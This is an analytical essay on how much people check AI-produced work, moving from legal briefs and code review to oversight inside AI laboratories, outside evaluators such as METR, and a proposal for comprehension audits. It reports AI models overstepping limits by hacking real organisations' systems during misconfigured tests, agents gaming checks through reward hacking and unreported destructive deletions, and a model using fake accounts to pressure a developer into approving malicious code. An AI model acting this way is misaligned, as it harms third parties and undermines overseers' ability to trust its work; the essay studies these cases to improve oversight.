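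Even a good checker can lead to more missed errors if people read less because of it. Suppose a large batch of draft briefs contains 100 errors, half of them invented cases and half misdescribed ones. Lawyers who read every case catch 70% of each kind, or 70 errors in total. With a checker that finds every invented case, the total rises to 85. But if the lawyers then read only half as effectively, they catch 35% of the misdescribed cases, and the total falls to about 68. The remaining errors are also ones that software can't find. The *Noland* lawyer relied on software instead of reading, but one case isn't enough to tell how common this is.

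Programmers say they let tests replace some of their reading, depending on the risk. In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, reviewers said they were far more willing to accept a low-risk AI-written cleanup because it passed its tests than a change to login or security code. If they behave as they say, they are using tests sensibly, because they still ask questions where a missed fault would do the most damage.

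AI code reviewers are harder to use in this way because nobody can list in advance what they check. A programmer can read a passing test to see which behaviour it covers, but when an AI reviewer makes no comment, it may have examined the risky part of the change and found it sound, or it may have missed the fault. If the same model wrote the code, it may have misread the task the same way both times. Sonar's survey suggests that AI review is common but does not show whether people on those teams now read less code.

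An AI reviewer's comments are more useful than the absence of comments, because a person can test them, as curl's maintainers did with the findings from Anthropic's scanner. LLVM requires the person who runs an automated review tool to do the same work before anyone posts its comments, rather than leaving it to the contributor who receives them.

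## What carries over to the oversight of more capable AI

AI companies use their models to build the next ones, so their researchers have to decide how closely to read what the models produce. A mistake there can be harder to undo than one in a brief or a software patch. Bodkin and colleagues point out that removing a flaw from a finished model can mean retraining it, and that the flaw may go unnoticed.

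### How much people in AI laboratories still read

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Google adds that its engineers approve the code, but an approval doesn't show that anyone read it. Between 2024 and the spring of 2026, the amount of code that a typical Anthropic engineer merged each day also grew eightfold, according to company figures relayed by The State of AI. The company cautions that line counts don't measure the code's quality. Still, if colleagues spent five hours a week reading one engineer's code in 2024, they would need 40 hours to read eight times as much at the same pace.

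The share of code AI writes is a poor measure of who directs the work, so Anthropic also sorts its research and development by how much of each task AI does. In August 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the work and at least "collaborates" on more than 90%. When Claude leads, it completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. As Bodkin and colleagues note, a person can do all of that without understanding the output. Nathan Calvin included the 26% figure in a list of criticisms of Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was ordinary business.

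Some staff say they have stopped reading the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code, and roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher. Roon says staff have little choice but to have a second copy of the company's Astra model read what the first one produced, though people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Boris Cherny, who created the coding tool Claude Code, wrote in July that Anthropic was on the third step of his scale of AI adoption, where people intervene only for exceptions, and was pushing towards the fourth.

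These remarks come from a handful of people and may not describe their colleagues, but no leading laboratory publishes figures on how much AI output its staff understand. Anthropic and OpenAI do report how often people intervene in an agent's work. A low rate could mean that the agent is doing well or that nobody is checking. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists pull request reviews among the measures that can block a harmful action. These reviews offer less protection than the list suggests if reviewers approve changes without reading them.

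### Conditions that strengthen or weaken checking

In law, research and open-source software, expectations about checking have become firmer when the check took little effort and didn't depend on the author, when a named person answered for the work, when an opponent had a reason to look for mistakes, and when failure brought a visible penalty. They have weakened when errors were rare or went unnoticed, when there was too much to read, and when people gained by working faster. This list comes from comparing a few communities, and nobody has tested it. Firm rules also don't guarantee good checking, since it is still unclear whether sanctions have made lawyers check more.

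| Condition | Example elsewhere | Inside AI laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| *Strengthens checking* | | |
| Cheap, independent check | Looking up a citation | Available for some code, seldom for research conclusions |
| Named responsible person | The lawyer who signs a filing | Somebody approves the work but may not understand it |
| Opponent paid to look | Avianca's lawyers | Absent, though some outside evaluators look by agreement |
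| Visible penalty | Fines and rejected papers | Mostly bad publicity |
| *Weakens checking* | | |
| Rare errors | Long runs of clean reviews | Increasingly present as models improve |
| High volume | Security reports to curl | Present |
| Invisible misses | Consultants' private reports | Present, because most of the work is confidential |
| Rewards for speed | Lawyers who save an hour by not reading cases | Present, because the companies are racing one another |

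The biggest difference is how long a check takes. A clerk can look up a case in minutes. But suppose a model tests a change to how a company trains its models and reports that the change makes them more honest. Reading the code might take days, and confirming the result might take weeks of computing time. Even then, if the test of honesty is a poor one, repeating it would only reproduce the mistake. Proof assistants avoid this problem for formal mathematics, but few research conclusions can be written as theorems.

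Rival AI companies would gain from exposing each other's mistakes, as opposing lawyers do, but they can't see each other's code. Avianca's lawyers didn't need Steven Schwartz's permission to look up the cases he cited, but anyone who wants to check work inside an AI company has to ask the company first.

### Outside evaluators who need permission

METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of AI models, has done the most public checking of this kind. In early 2026 it ran a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot as an assessment of misalignment risks from agents used inside the companies. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

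The terms of access affect what an evaluator can find and publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it did neither. The three METR reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had less confidence in the safeguards, and thought Anthropic's methods might fail to detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude.

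On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff closer access, letting them use its internal tools and systems almost as its own risk team does (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). The next reviews drew on much more internal evidence, but readers could see less of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. Competition therefore limits outside checking as well as encouraging speed. METR could publish its main conclusions and state that it had relied on redacted material, but readers have to trust its interpretation, which METR called uncertain.

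METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Before these reviews appeared, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company and too small. Some METR staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and share a research centre with a few of them, as METR had disclosed. An accountant with ties that close would often have to withdraw from an audit. The published disagreements weaken this argument, since an evaluator who only wanted to please the company would not have written them. They don't answer Gyges's other objection, that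 Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor.

### What Anthropic's search for incidents missed

In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and found three cases where a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. TechSpot reports that Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking a system after recognising that it was probably real. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was not part of the exercise.

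According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The agent overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the gap in August while preparing transcripts to share with METR, before METR had read any of them. A second person reading the original 141,000 transcripts would not have found the January incident, because the error was in choosing what to read. A review can therefore help before it takes place, as it also does when engineers work more carefully because they expect a colleague to check their work.

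Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those, found the four known incidents again and found nothing else as severe. Finding all four is weak evidence that the search was thorough, because a search that caught only 70% of such incidents would still find all four 24% of the time (0.7⁴). The first scan would also miss harm that left no trace of internet access.

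As with other organisations' incidents, the remedy depends on which cause the company picks. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the behaviour was best understood as a result of the misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz reports that the company later walked this back, and that Amodei agreed it could have handled the matter better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Correcting the network settings addresses only the poor operational security.

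In its first disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic encouraged other AI laboratories to do reviews like its own, much as Finnemore and Sikkink's norm entrepreneurs would. But voluntary disclosure doesn't reveal how many failures remain unknown. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August risk report also disclosed a gap in an automated filter, relevant to chemical and biological weapons, that nobody at Anthropic had noticed for eleven months.

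### Errors shaped to pass the check

If a model invents a court case, looking it up in a legal database exposes the error, because the model did not tailor the case to pass that check. Other errors are harder to catch because they arise from the check itself. Developers often train models by rewarding work that passes an automated test, which can favour shortcuts that pass the test but leave the real task undone. Researchers call this reward hacking.

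Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat while doing ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example in which an agent was asked to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

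Among the 20 models tested, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Gray Swan designed the scenarios to reveal cheating, so the rates may be quite different in everyday work. The comparison between models is more useful, because a team that switches models could need far more checking even if the new model's output looks just as good. Low rates still matter at high volume, since an agent that cheated in 0.8% of 10,000 daily tasks would do so 80 times a day.

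Cheating also distorts the evidence that people use to decide how much to check. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 faults and the tests catch 60. After an update there are still 100 faults, but 30 are now shortcuts that get around the tests. If the tests catch 60% of the other 70, they find 42. A reviewer who sees fewer failed tests may conclude that the agent has improved and so read less of its work, although the number of faults reaching users has risen from 40 to 58.

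People, too, shape their work to pass checks. Lawyers have removed the quotation marks from invented quotations and left the false claims in place, and people submitting reports to the curl project stopped admitting that they used AI. But a person usually has to deceive reviewers one case at a time, while a habit that a model picks up in training can appear in every copy of that model.

Such cases are hard to count. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests and compared the results with examples that people had identified. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the model may have missed some cases. According to The Decoder, the institute warned that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) proposes building known loopholes into the tasks so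 that software can detect when an agent uses one, because human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable. This gives a reliable count for the planted loopholes but can't reveal every other way of cheating.

Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a record of their teammates' work. Even with an empty record, 33% cheated when told that passing the visible tests was enough. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, and many did so again on a new problem. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

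The result resembles Cialdini and colleagues' finding that visitors to a car park dropped more litter when there was already litter on the ground. The cause may be different, because a language model tends to continue patterns in the text it receives and needn't have any belief about what others think is right. Vaid's conclusion that rejection offers little protection seems slightly too strong, since only 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the example. Still, a team that lets agents share their work would do better to remove rejected cheats from the record than to leave them in with a warning.

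The most worrying case for human reviewers comes from the AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5, in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Judging whether a contributor seems sincere gives a maintainer little protection against this. Newer models behaved better in the tests, but Anthropic and the institute disagree over whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being tested. If it was due to awareness, good test results would be weaker evidence of how those models behave in real use.

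### A proposal to audit people's understanding

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which examine the people responsible for AI-written research. They build on work by Lin and colleagues, who argue that oversight becomes meaningless below some minimum level of human understanding and suggest regular tests that people take without AI. Lin and colleagues did not specify how a laboratory should run these tests or what it should do when someone fails. Nobody has measured the minimum, so Bodkin and colleagues replace it with a practical standard that auditors can grade.

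Auditors, ideally from outside the company, first spend enough time inside it to learn its systems. They then select a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a finished experiment or a new way of training a model. It can include hundreds of code changes, or the work of hundreds of agents running at once. They may choose it at random, because it is important, or because records suggest people paid it little attention. The auditors read the code, results and decision records and prepare questions before they tell the team that its work was chosen, so the team has too little time to learn the work from scratch.

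At a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the team has to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and how they reached their results. They may use AI to find and display material but not to analyse it or answer for them. They also have to disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work. Each important aspect needs at least one team member who can answer questions about it. The standard is strictest for the design, the code's behaviour and the research process. The team doesn't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because the field as a whole often can't.

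The auditors then grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A single critical gap results in a failure. A conditional pass sets a deadline for closing smaller gaps. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including internal releases, until the auditors confirm that somebody understands it. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its right to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

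LLVM's policy, which requires contributors to be able to answer questions about their changes, is a simpler version of the same idea. The audits add a random element, an examiner who doesn't depend on the work and a fixed consequence. Court sanctions can give lawyers a reason to hide their mistakes. The audits avoid this problem because the penalty falls on the release, and the proposal forbids managers to punish the individuals who couldn't answer. A delayed release could still cost the company a great deal, so the pressure may shift from the researchers to the auditors.

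Auditing a sample is enough to detect a widespread problem. If a share f of the company's work would fail, and the auditors pick n pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is:

**1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

If 10% of teams should fail an audit, 22 audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. If 5% should fail, the same chance requires 45 audits. These figures assume that audits catch every team that should fail. If they catch only 70% of such teams, the 10% case requires 32 audits instead of 22.

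No laboratory has tried the proposal. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot of 22 audits with no binding consequences. They expect it to take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, excluding the time needed to train the auditors and give them access. The staff time is small compared with the time that AI saves a laboratory. Qualified auditors are probably scarcer, since the laboratories would like to hire the same people.

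A pilot could also produce an ambiguous result. If the auditors found no gaps, the staff might understand their work well or the questions might be too easy, and Bodkin and colleagues admit that their design couldn't distinguish between these explanations. To check, a laboratory could ask a few volunteers to present work they had not read. If the volunteers also passed, the audit would need harder questions.

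The audits address the loss of understanding more directly than deliberate deception. There is some evidence of this loss. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and, on average, saved no significant time. But a team that can explain its code perfectly could still miss a well-hidden flaw. The grading also does not penalize poor scientific judgement, so a team that understands its own bad experiment would pass.

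### The case for less human reading

Better models may justify less reading of their output, as calibrated trust would suggest. The State of AI summarises a case in which Claude, working on its own, shipped more than 800 fixes and cut an error rate by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Reading every fix closely would have used up much of the time saved, and the fall in the error rate was evidence that the fixes worked.

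Automated review can also cover more material than people ever could. At one transcript a minute, a person would need about 77 working years to read Anthropic's 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The alternative is often no review at all. Human reading also isn't a very high standard to beat, since many invented references have passed peer review.

Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI review is no substitute for human understanding until someone shows that it is adequate. That is reasonable for work that could make a future model dangerous, but too strict as a general rule. If a laboratory can measure the result without relying on the model, as with an error rate that users would notice, it can learn from the outcome. The argument for reading less is weakest where the model could influence the measurement or where harm would appear only after release.

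People can add most by checking what the automated reviewer has passed. Suppose a batch of changes contains 100 faults, and the reviewing model overlooks 20 of them because it misunderstands the task in the same way as the model that wrote the code. If it reads everything and catches half of the other 80, it finds 40. People who read a random 5% of the changes and catch 70% of the faults in them find between three and four. Automated review finds more than ten times as many faults, but never any of the 20. Over ten such batches, the people would find about seven faults of that kind, enough to show that the model consistently misses them.

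A laboratory can also test its automated reviewers directly. Chan and colleagues, whose proposal Bodkin and colleagues discuss, suggest telling an AI system to sabotage experiments and seeing whether the company's usual monitoring catches it. This would give a catch rate for the kinds of sabotage the testers thought to try.
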